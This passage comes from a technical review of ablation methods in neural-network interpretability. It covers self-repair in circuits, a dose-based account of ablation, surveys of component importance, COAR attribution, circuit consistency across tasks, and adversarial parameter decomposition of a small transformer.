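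Evidence from other circuits is weaker. Gong and colleagues ablated heads of four kinds in GPT-2 small and compared each remaining head's growth with how much it repaired on new prompts. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, they used the method to add heads to circuits that continue repeated sequences. The chosen heads helped more than random ones in all eight models, but more than the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

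The method can still miss threefold redundancy, because if two dormant backups could each fully replace the primary, either one would compensate when the other was removed. It works on the IOI circuit because the eight backups each do only part of the primary's work.

### An ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that compensate for an ablated one already respond to it in the intact model, rather than starting only when it fails. In their view, a line relates the response of these backup components to the strength of the ablated component's signal, and removing that component gives only one point on the line. Researchers can see the rest by varying the signal gradually, like the dose of a drug.

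Ahmad and colleagues asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, setting one or two neurons to the values they had for the partner statement removed 53–57% of the total difference between the logits for "true" and "false". Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core.

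Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. With m the midpoint of the two and Δ = a(x′) − a(x), setting the neuron to a value v gives it the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. On the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the output at 5, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, 4, where the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and a dose of −1 sets it to 3, the neuron's output on the false statement.

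| Value given to the neuron | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −4 | +4 |

Zero ablation makes the neuron's signal four times as strong on both statements and reverses it on the true one, instead of removing it. This happens because the neuron's level is high relative to its contrast, so zero is far from both natural values. Mean ablation does better on average but can go wrong on individual pairs. If the mean over all statements is 4 and the neuron outputs 4.2 and 4.0 on another pair, setting it to 4 gives the true statement a dose of −1. Under resample ablation, the dose depends on which statement supplies the value. With all three methods, the dose varies from prompt to prompt without the researcher choosing it, which could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

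### The law and the components that follow it

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how other components behave at each dose. They set the core to a dose λ, replaced a downstream component's value with the one it has on the partner statement when the core there is at the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much of the margin for the right answer disappeared. This is the component's contribution E, which is negative if the component opposes the right answer. For doses between +1 and −1, they found that

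E = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how strongly the component responds to the core. At a dose of 0, the core carries no information about the answer, so "own" is what the component contributes using information from other routes. A component with a positive slope, which Ahmad and colleagues call a relay, passes on the core's signal and weakens with it. A component with a negative slope, which they call a counterweight, becomes more favourable to the right answer as the signal weakens.

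Ahmad and colleagues chose the components to test by searching the weights for neurons and other directions that promote or suppress words such as "true", "lie" and "fake". Of the 81 components downstream of the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They acknowledge that the ratio of counterweights to relays may reflect how they chose the components.

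The counterweights repair more in some models than in others. In Gemma 2, with the core at −1, a single neuron restored 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. In Llama 3, under the same conditions, replacing the strongest counterweight reduced the remaining margin on true statements by only 1.7%.

The weights also predict roughly which components respond most. A component's slope tends to be larger when the weights it reads through more closely match the direction in which the core writes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But the match doesn't predict the slope's sign, and it predicts a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope's size.

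Ahmad and colleagues also applied the law to GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, where their intervention could reach ten heads. Seven of these followed the law, and all were counterweights. They conclude that the backup behaviour is the release of a response already present in the intact model, and that self-repair has a single mechanism.

That goes too far, because deletion also changes the normalisation factor. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes that they checked in their strongest counterweights, but they swapped values instead of deleting them, and a swap does not necessarily shrink the residual stream. They accept that researchers who delete components still have to control for normalisation. Their main evidence also comes from one task with a one-word answer. Beyond a dose of −1, most components stop following the line and level off, so the law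 is of little use for predicting the effect of a zero ablation with a dose of −4.

### Dormant backups or standing opposition

The shape of the response should distinguish a backup that switches on only when the core's signal is lost from a component that responds all along. The backup's contribution should stay flat as the dose falls from +1 and rise only past some threshold, while the other component's contribution should change as soon as the dose does.

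The 68 reliable slopes do not show that the components respond linearly, since a component with a threshold would also have a slope. The better test is whether the line predicts responses at doses not used to fit it. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then tested it at +½ and −½, where its predictions missed by a median of up to 9% of each component's range. To judge that figure, suppose that a component has no effect until the dose reaches 0, after which its effect rises to 1.

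| Dose | +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional response | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Response with a threshold at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Line fitted to the threshold response at +1, 0 and −1 | −0.17 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

At the two half doses, the line misses the threshold response by only 0.08, or 8% of its range. A median miss of 9% therefore rules out an abrupt jump but not a gradual rise that starts halfway. The evidence for a linear response is stronger for the components that Ahmad and colleagues feature. The largest miss was between 1% and 3% for one neuron in each of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but 7% for one in Gemma 2. They also report that adding a curved term hardly changed the slopes, but when doses are spaced evenly around zero, that would be true even if the response were curved.

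A straight line also would not show that a component opposes the answer in the intact model. In Gong and colleagues' formula, a perfectly dormant backup contributes (1 − q)w. If q falls gradually from 1 to 0, this contribution rises from zero in a straight line, so the backup obeys the dose law despite being dormant. Ahmad and colleagues list a component that closely matches this backup, and others that behave quite differently in the intact model. The contributions below are in logits and follow from their fitted values. The fit is the share of the variation that the line explains.

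| Component | Intact (+1) | Signal removed (0) | Signal reversed (−1) | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, layer 27, neuron 13033 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 | 97% |
| Mistral, layer 24, neuron 4907 | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.19 | 90% |
| Mistral, layer 22, a direction in head 20 | +0.22 | +0.30 | +0.39 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5, layer 27, neuron 15192 | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.10 | 97% |

The first three are counterweights by the formal definition because their slopes are negative, while neuron 15192 is a relay. Of the three, only Qwen's neuron 13033 fits the description of a standing opponent, and removing the core's signal weakens its opposition without ending it. Mistral's neuron 4907 contributes almost nothing until the signal weakens, as a dormant backup would. The direction in head 20 helps from the start and helps more as the signal weakens. Calling all 52 counterweights "standing opposition" therefore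 hides differences in what they do in the intact model.

The IOI backups do not fit either label neatly. With the name movers intact, the backups as a group contributed 0.57 to the logit difference, so their direct effect already favored the right name. Their response grew as Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then three name movers. This fits a graded response better than a single switch, although three steps are too few to show the shape of the response.

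The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Ablating a head does not change any weights, so the intact model already contains the rule that determines how a backup responds. Gong and colleagues prove that a component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model may not reveal that rule. Ahmad and colleagues find traces of it in the weights, which the proof does not cover. The accounts do disagree about how backups respond to changes smaller than full ablation, and this affects how researchers should look for them. If the response is proportional, researchers can detect it by changing the name movers slightly, within the range of values that occur naturally. If there is a threshold, small changes will miss the response and researchers have to remove the name movers altogether.

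Lowering the name movers' signal in many small steps could show whether the eight documented backups respond gradually or switch on at a threshold. The experiment would need to plot each prompt's response separately, because averaging over prompts with sharp thresholds at different signal levels could still produce what looks like a straight line.

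## Surveys across whole models, tasks and published papers

In most of the experiments so far, researchers begin with one behaviour and look for the components responsible for it. Others ablate components throughout a network, or compare the same ablations across many tasks, to find out what is true of components and circuits in general.

### Selective units and important units

Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers have both paid special attention to neurons that respond to only one kind of thing. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues asked whether such neurons matter more than others. For each unit of an image classifier (a neuron or a feature map), they computed

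selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. A unit that is equally active on every class scores 0, and a unit that is active on only one class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then ablated units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. They suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, but noted that they had measured selectivity for classes and not for simpler features such as edges.

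Amjad and colleagues attribute much of this result to pooling units from different layers. Selectivity tends to rise with depth, while ablations do more damage in early layers. Suppose two early units have selectivities of 0.2 and 0.4 and cause losses of 5 and 6 when removed, and two late units have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.8 and cause losses of 1 and 2. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit causes the larger loss, but across all four units selectivity and loss are negatively correlated. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. When Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons within a single layer of fully connected ReLU networks, the more selective neurons mattered more.

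That doesn't settle the disagreement, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at layers separately and found no relationship in the later ones. The experiments also differ because Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively, since removing just one often had a negligible effect. Selective neurons may therefore be important as a group even if removing any one of them does little.

The damage also depends on the whole network. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. When they removed random units, these networks lost accuracy faster than those trained on the correct labels. Among CIFAR-10 networks with 96 different training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. A researcher who wants to show that particular components matter therefore needs to know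 how removing random ones affects the same network.

### Removing heads and layers

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from a translation model and from BERT, an early language model. In one part of the translation model, only 8 of 96 heads made a statistically significant difference when removed alone, and 4 of those 8 removals improved the translations. But the researchers could remove only about 20% of the translation model's heads together, and about 40% of BERT's, before performance dropped noticeably. If the heads' effects were independent, they should have been able to remove far more at once.

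Later researchers removed whole layers. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov et al., 2024) reports that some language models could lose up to half of their layers with little loss on question-answering tests, after a small amount of retraining to repair the damage. But the retrained models' error in predicting ordinary text rose steadily as more layers were removed, so the question-answering tests missed a real loss. The retraining also means that the results reflect what the remaining layers can learn to do, not only what they did before. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad et al., 2024) tested models without retraining. They kept 72–95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token when a layer was deleted or swapped with its neighbour, and changes to the middle layers did the least harm.

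### What an average hides

A component may be essential for a few inputs even if removing it barely changes the network's average performance. Amjad and colleagues cite an experiment on an image classifier in which other researchers removed from one layer the ten units that carried the most information about a given class. The probability of detecting that class fell by more than 40% on average, although removing single units had little effect on overall accuracy.

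In a more extreme case, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, removed 8 of the 22,720 convolutional filters in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences fell from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy hardly changed. If all classes are equally common, a drop of 46 percentage points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.046 points. These eight filters would therefore have seemed dispensable in a survey that reported only average accuracy.

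A test set may contain none of the inputs for which a component matters. Shah and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images after adding a blue square to half of the aeroplanes. Adding the square to test images then lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. Removing 25 filters raised it to 84%, but changed accuracy on images without the square by at most 1 percentage point. Testing only on images without the square would therefore make these filters look unused, even though much of the square's influence depends on them.

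### Predicting the effect of joint ablations

Shah and colleagues found these filters with a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). It estimates how much each component contributes to the network's output on one input, using ablations of many components at a time. For an input z, let f(z, S) be the output after the researcher ablates the set of components S. COAR approximates it by

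f(z, S) ≈ b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the components i that are not in S

so each component adds a fixed amount wᵢ whenever it is present. To find the amounts, Shah and colleagues ablate a random set of components, record the output, repeat this tens of thousands of times and fit b and the wᵢ by linear regression. The output is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, and the ablation sets the components' weights to zero.

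| Network | Components | Share ablated each time | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet, 1,000 classes) | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer (ImageNet) | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

They tested the fitted model on new random sets. The average correlation between its predictions and the true outputs was 0.74 for the ResNet-18 and 0.65 for the ResNet-50. Adding up the effects of ablating the ResNet-50's filters one at a time gave a correlation of only 0.34. They report that COAR also makes useful predictions for the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2.

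A correlation of 0.74 means that the sum accounts for roughly 55% of the variation in the output, and 0.65 means about 42%. That is a lot for a model with no interactions, given how non-linear these networks are. Some of the remaining variation is probably error in the fit, so it is not an exact measure of the interactions. The ResNet-50, for example, has 22,720 amounts to estimate from 100,000 noisy measurements. Correlation also ignores errors of scale, so predictions that were all half the right size would have the same correlation.

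COAR's scores partly include interactions between components, which helps explain why it beats single ablations. Suppose each component is ablated independently with probability α, which is nearly true when the network is large. In an OR gate, where either A or B suffices, the average output is 1 with A present and 1 − α with A ablated, because the output is then 1 only if B is present. The fitted score for A is the difference, α. In an AND gate, A makes a difference only if B is present, so its score is 1 − α.

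| Gate | Single removal | COAR at α = 5% | COAR at α = 10% | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | ½ |
| A AND B | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | ½ |

COAR's scores therefore describe a lightly damaged network, while Shapley values average over every degree of damage. Redundant components get small positive scores. At α = 5%, the fitted model for the OR gate predicts an output of about 0.90 when both components are removed, but the true output is 0. This error would hardly affect the correlation in a network with thousands of components, because only about 1 random set in 400 contains both. The predictions can therefore be accurate for random sets but very poor for a set chosen because its members duplicate one another.

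The fit also gets worse as the share of filters ablated moves away from the share used for fitting. For the ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when Shah and colleagues ablated 15% of the filters instead of 10%. They suggest that a linear form may be too simple and that decision trees or other non-linear models might do better. Even a perfect fit would show only how the chosen ablation affects the output, not what any filter computes or which filters work together.

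### Measuring whether circuits are consistent and specific

COAR scores each component separately for each input, whereas circuit researchers usually want one circuit for a whole task. This assumes that the same components recur from prompt to prompt and that the circuit differs from those of other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested both assumptions, calling the first consistency and the second specificity.

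They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in base and instruction-tuned versions, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating true-or-false expressions, IOI (completing a sentence with the right name), a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a passage, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions, one easy and one hard. They extracted circuits from 1,000 prompts per task and measured accuracy on 200 others.

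For each prompt i, an attribution method scored every component, and the top 10% formed that prompt's circuit Cᵢ. The task's circuit S contains every component that appears in at least half of the Cᵢ. From these sets they computed three measures:

reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without S) / intact accuracy

specificity gap = loss on a task from ablating its own circuit − average loss on it from ablating the other five circuits

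The random set has the same size and mix of component types as the circuit S but shares no members with it. If the intact model's accuracy is 100%, and ablating the random set lowers it to 80% while ablating the circuit lowers it to 20%, necessity is 0.6. A specificity gap near zero means that ablating another task's circuit lowers accuracy on a task about as much as ablating the task's own circuit.

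Li and Subramani ran everything at two scales. The coarse components were attention heads and whole MLPs, which number between 234 and 1,188 per model. The fine components were single MLP neurons, which number between about 229,000 and 350,000. They also used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). EAP-IG is the method that did well on InterpBench, attribution patching with integrated gradients. RelP uses a modified gradient meant to predict the effects of patching more accurately. The table gives the median for reuse and the mean for each of the other measures.

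| | Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity, zero ablation | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Necessity, mean ablation | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

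The coarse circuits are consistent but not specific, while the neuron circuits show the opposite pattern. For mean ablation, Li and Subramani averaged each component's activations over the corrupted prompts of the task being tested, separately at each token position. Accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and MLPs, and 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. The low specificity of the coarse circuits is therefore unlikely to come only from zero ablation deleting a constant that every task needs.

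In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents were about as specific as neuron circuits and had only a tenth as many members. But their mean reuse was only 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and over 90% for heads and MLPs.

The coarse circuits are so large that the results are harder to interpret. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuits for addition contained an average of 23.7 of the model's 26 MLPs. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit included all 28. Removing nearly every MLP should ruin almost any task, and once accuracy is close to its floor, the specificity gap has to be close to zero. The necessity scores have a related problem, because a random set drawn from outside the circuit cannot contain as many MLPs as the circuit when few or none are left. Some of the damage attributed to the task's circuit may therefore come from the number of MLPs removed.

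A further experiment is less open to this objection. Li and Subramani kept only the components found in every prompt's circuit. For each pair of tasks, they then separately ablated the components shared by both circuits and those exclusive to one. Ablating the shared components did the most damage for every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to one task usually harmed other tasks as much as that task. Ablating those exclusive to addition, however, removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. A coarse circuit can therefore contain a part specific to its task, but most of these circuits did not.

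### What a shared circuit means

If a circuit found for one task is also needed for others, the original ablation still shows that the first task needs those components. But it doesn't explain what distinguishes that task from the others, and editing the circuit to change one behaviour is likely to change others.

Two tasks that share components do not necessarily use the same algorithm, though researchers have often taken sharing as a sign that they do. Li and Subramani cite a study of GPT-2 medium in which the IOI circuit shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Li and Subramani also found heavy overlap between the circuits for addition and science questions, which seem unlikely to share an algorithm. The shared parts may do general work that every task needs, such as putting tokens into a usable form. Two circuits may also share an MLP block but use mostly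 different neurons within it.

The neuron circuits support this last explanation to some extent. Their overlap, measured as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either, was at most 0.19 for every pair of tasks except the two sets of science questions, where it was 0.35 to 0.56. There is also some evidence of general-purpose components. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks shared 14 MLPs and 3 attention heads. One of the heads is an attention sink. Another sent 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in IOI sentences, so it seems to attend to whichever tokens matter in the current task. Li and Subramani examined only 16 prompts per task and did not analyse the MLPs.

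The IOI results also show that looking only at latents shared across prompts can miss those that each prompt depends on. Ablating the 256 latents that recurred in Gemma 2 2B's IOI circuits left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of latents reduced the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while different latents select the name in different sentences. This is plausible, but the second ablation also removed at least four times as many latents, which must account for some of the extra damage.

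### How much circuits vary

A circuit computed from one sample of prompts is an estimate, and another sample could give a different circuit. Méloux and colleagues make this argument in another 2025 paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, and test the stability of circuits found by EAP-IG. They resampled the input data, paraphrased prompts, changed the method's settings and added noise to the causal analysis. The circuits' structure varied considerably and was sensitive to the settings. They recommend that researchers routinely report how stable a circuit is. This problem differs from that of several circuits in one tiny network all passing the same test, because here the procedure itself returns different circuits.

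Changing the attribution method can change a circuit more than changing the task does. For the same task, the coarse circuits that Li and Subramani found with EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. The methods may disagree partly because they estimate different things. Li and Subramani's version of RelP takes its gradient on the corrupted prompt, which corresponds to denoising, while EAP-IG averages gradients at five points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. Components that interact with the rest of the network should score differently under the two methods, as they do when researchers noise and denoise them directly.

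Reuse also depends on the cut-off for including a component in the task's circuit. With EAP-IG, the components found in at least 85% of prompts made up an average of 60.8% of each prompt's coarse circuit, and those found in every prompt made up 38.5%. The high reuse in the table therefore depends on a cut-off of only half of the prompts. For neurons, reuse was practically zero at the 85% cut-off.

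Component reuse also changes during training. Li and Subramani measured it in released checkpoints from throughout the training of OLMo-2-1B, a smaller model, counting only components that appeared in at least 95% of prompts. Reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task, and stayed below 27% for most of the remaining trillions. The model still performed close to chance on most tasks for much of that early period, so the early consistency can't be a sign that it had learned a stable way to solve them.

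### What published papers assume

Lin and Liu found no section on causal assumptions in ten interpretability papers, and they also checked those papers for what they call validation metric substitution. A paper does this if it presents a good score, such as high faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without stating what else must be true for the score to support the claim.

By their count, five of the ten papers did this and three did it in part. The other two, one by Makelov and colleagues, were about ways such scores mislead. None of the ten included a test that could have refuted an assumption, though three partly examined how sensitive their conclusions were. One person coded all ten papers.

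Lin and Liu had two people independently code 30 papers. Again, neither coder found a section on assumptions in any of them. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.43 for substitution and 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. When another person recoded the papers, kappa for disclosure was 0.08 against the stricter set of labels.

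As with the ten papers, Lin and Liu don't offer these counts as an estimate for the whole field. They acknowledge that the exact numbers depend on the coding rules and that the coders of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. The second limitation is more serious than they allow. A section listing assumptions would normally appear in the main text, so finding none in 30 abstracts adds almost nothing to the evidence from the ten papers whose text they searched. They interpret the coders' disagreement about disclosure as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly, but coders might also disagree because abstracts are short or the coding rules are hard to apply.

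## Splitting a network by removing many parts at once

Li and Subramani found circuits that recurred across prompts or were specific to a task, depending on how they had divided the network before ablating any of it. Parameter decomposition uses ablation to make that division. It splits the network's weights into pieces so that, on any given input, a researcher can remove most of the pieces without changing the output.

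A network's weights can be written as one long vector, which can then be split into smaller parts, each a vector of the same length, that add up to the original. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, imagine a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may be scattered over many neurons and several layers, but together they make up one vector. Changing the weights along this vector should change the output on text where the network uses the fact, and removing the vector from the weights should make no difference on any other text.

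### From attributions to adversarial masks

The 2025 paper called its method attribution-based parameter decomposition. It splits the network's weights into components that are each as large as the whole network. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, then runs the network with only the k highest-ranked components. One loss trains all the components to add up to the original weights, a second trains the k selected ones to reproduce the original output, and a third favours components that span few directions and few layers. The method recovered known mechanisms in three toy networks. But storing such large components takes a lot of memory, gradients can be a poor guide to what an ablation would do, and the researcher has to choose k in advance.

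Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed these three problems. They split each weight matrix W into rank-one pieces, the simplest matrices there are:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

A rank-one piece measures how far the incoming activation a points along one direction, v_c, and writes that amount along another, u_c, so its output is (v_c·a)u_c. A matrix can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows the method to separate mechanisms that share neurons.

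In place of k and the gradients, the method has a causal importance g_c(x) for each piece c and input x. This is a number from 0 to 1, predicted by small networks that train alongside the pieces. It determines which masks are permitted, a mask being a number that multiplies the piece:

m_c = g_c(x) + [1 − g_c(x)] r_c, where r_c can be anything from 0 to 1

A piece with importance 1 always has a mask of 1, so it stays whole. A piece with importance 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1, so it may be removed fully, partly or not at all. A piece with importance 0.95 can be reduced by at most 5%. The output should stay approximately the same under every combination of permitted masks. There are infinitely many combinations, so Bushnaq and colleagues draw random ones during training and penalise any change in the output. They also penalise importance itself, because otherwise the method could avoid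 the first penalty by giving every piece an importance of 1.

The two methods disagreed about one toy network. The attribution-based method split an output matrix into 100 components, roughly one for each input feature, whereas the random-mask method found 50 components that were all needed for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues blame the earlier result on a poor choice of k. But their own method also produced about one component per feature when they set the penalty on importance too high, so a decomposition can still depend on its settings.

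In 2026, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire added masks chosen to change the output as much as possible. Gradient ascent adjusts the values of r to increase the change, and training then adjusts the pieces and importances to reduce it. This method, called adversarial parameter decomposition, has five losses.

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging permitted masks the optimiser finds |
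| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output under random permitted masks |
| Importance | High importance values |
| Frequency | Pieces that are important on many tokens |
| Remainder | The size of whatever part of W the pieces leave out |

The remainder is W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ. It always has importance 0, so the network should work equally well with or without it. The frequency loss is higher for one piece needed on half of all tokens than for two pieces each needed on a quarter. This encourages the method to separate two unrelated jobs that happen to fit into a single rank-one piece.

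Testing a decomposition with random masks alone can miss serious faults because the errors tend to cancel. Suppose a decomposition has 100 pairs of supposedly unneeded pieces, and in each pair one piece adds 1 to a logit and the other subtracts 1. Under random masks, the total error is typically about 4, but an optimiser can produce an error of 100 by keeping every positive piece and removing every negative one. Braun and colleagues report that when they trained with random masks only, an optimiser could find permitted masks that made the output worse than random.

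### Why every combination matters

A weaker test would remove all the unneeded pieces together and check that the output stays the same. This would miss pieces that cancel each other out. If A adds 4 to a logit and B subtracts 4, removing both changes nothing, so the weaker test allows an importance of 0 for each. But removing only B raises the logit by 4, so the stricter test gives both pieces an importance of 1.

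The table shows the two tests applied to this pair and to some of the earlier logic gates, with every component starting clean.

| Structure | Fewest pieces needed if the rest go together | Fewest pieces needed if the rest go in any combination |
|---|---|---|
| A and B cancel | None | A and B |
| A AND B | A and B | A and B |
| A OR B | A or B | A or B |
| (A AND B) OR (C AND D) | One of the two pairs | One of the two pairs |

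The last row improves on noising and denoising components one at a time, which would miss all four. A decomposition needs to keep only one of the two complete routes to the output.

Braun and colleagues also give a more extreme counterexample to the weaker test. Their decomposition has one component for each text in the training data, and that component on its own makes the network give the right output for that text. Its importance is 1 on that text and 0 on all others. One more component, with importance 0 everywhere, makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition passes the weaker test perfectly, because only the matching component is kept for each text, but it is a lookup table that anyone could construct from the network's outputs without looking inside the network.

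The lookup table fails the stricter test. On any one text, the components invented for other texts have importance 0, so adding any of them back should leave the output unchanged, but nothing about how they were built ensures this.

This requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations of single texts. If one set of pieces accounts for the output on one text and another set does so for a second text, the two sets together should work for both, since the extra pieces are unneeded in each case. Without this property, thousands of correct explanations of individual predictions might not combine into an explanation of the network.

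### A small language model

Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. On average, 205 pieces had an importance above 0 at each token.

The table compares the original model with several versions of the decomposed model, all of which leave out the remainder. The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it predicted text as well as each version does.

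| Pieces present | Loss on new text | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random permitted masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The pieces that the method labels as needed reproduce most of the model's behaviour, but only as well as the model did after about an eighth of its training. Random masks, which leave half of each unneeded piece in place on average, give better predictions than removing those pieces completely, so the pieces labelled unneeded must still contribute something.

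Masks chosen to do damage are a harder test. During training, an optimiser searches for these masks, taking only three steps per batch and carrying the masks over to the next batch. The decomposition might learn to resist those particular masks, so for the evaluation Braun and colleagues start from new masks and run the optimiser for more steps.

| Steps taken by the optimiser | KL divergence from the original model |
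|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the optimiser has pushed the divergence far above that by altering only the remainder and the parts of pieces classed as dispensable under the method. Braun and colleagues accept that the decomposition is not robust at this level.

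### The princess and the crown

To explain one prediction, Braun and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and learned new importances for that prediction alone. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". When they learned the importances without random or adversarial masks, only six pieces remained. Four of these carry information from "princess" to the position of "lost" through the first MLP and the last attention layer. The other two are in the layer 2 MLP, where they respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

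When they included random and adversarial masks, 150 pieces remained. They then measured the probability of the right pronoun under three treatments of everything else. They repeated the measurements for "The prince lost his crown", where the intact model gives "his" a probability of 0.512.

| Pieces kept | Importances used as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princess: 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
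| Princess: 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Prince: 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The six pieces predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does, as do circuits that leave out opposing components. According to Braun and colleagues, the six pieces are enough to make "her" likely, but they do not suppress other pathways that favour different words. An optimiser can therefore eliminate the prediction by restoring some of those pathways and leaving out whatever normally restrains them. Using random masks to find the pieces did not prevent this, as the probability of "her" also fell below 0.0005 for a set of 14 pieces found that way.

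The six pieces are part of the mechanism, but the test shows that they are far from all of it. Removing one of them, in the last attention layer's output, changes the intact model's top prediction from "her" to "his". The same six also predict "her" in "The lady lost her crown".

The larger set also has limits. Braun and colleagues selected it with an optimiser that took four steps, so a probability of 0.443 does not show that the set would survive a stronger attack. They trace only its main pathways and do not try to explain what most of the 150 pieces do. The comparison with the prince is encouraging, since 95 of the 150 pieces reappear at the same positions in the set for that prompt, while the pieces that carry femaleness do not.

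### Closing a bracket

The second case is the prediction of ">" after "< u , v" (0.547 in the intact model), which has a more independent check. Braun and colleagues found a set of 158 pieces when they used adversarial masks and a set of 14 when they didn't. They then removed the pieces in the larger set that write the layer 1 attention output at "v".

| Where they removed the layer 1 output pieces | Probability of ">" |
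|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.015 |
| The 158-piece set, with adversarial masks on the rest | 0.021 |
| The 158-piece set, with importances used as masks | About 1.000 |

Removing the layer 1 attention pieces from the intact model almost eliminates the prediction, although they look dispensable when importances are used as masks. The adversarial test correctly shows that these pieces matter, and the ablation that confirms this used no adversarial masks. This example is therefore better evidence for the method than the princess case, though it is still a single prompt.

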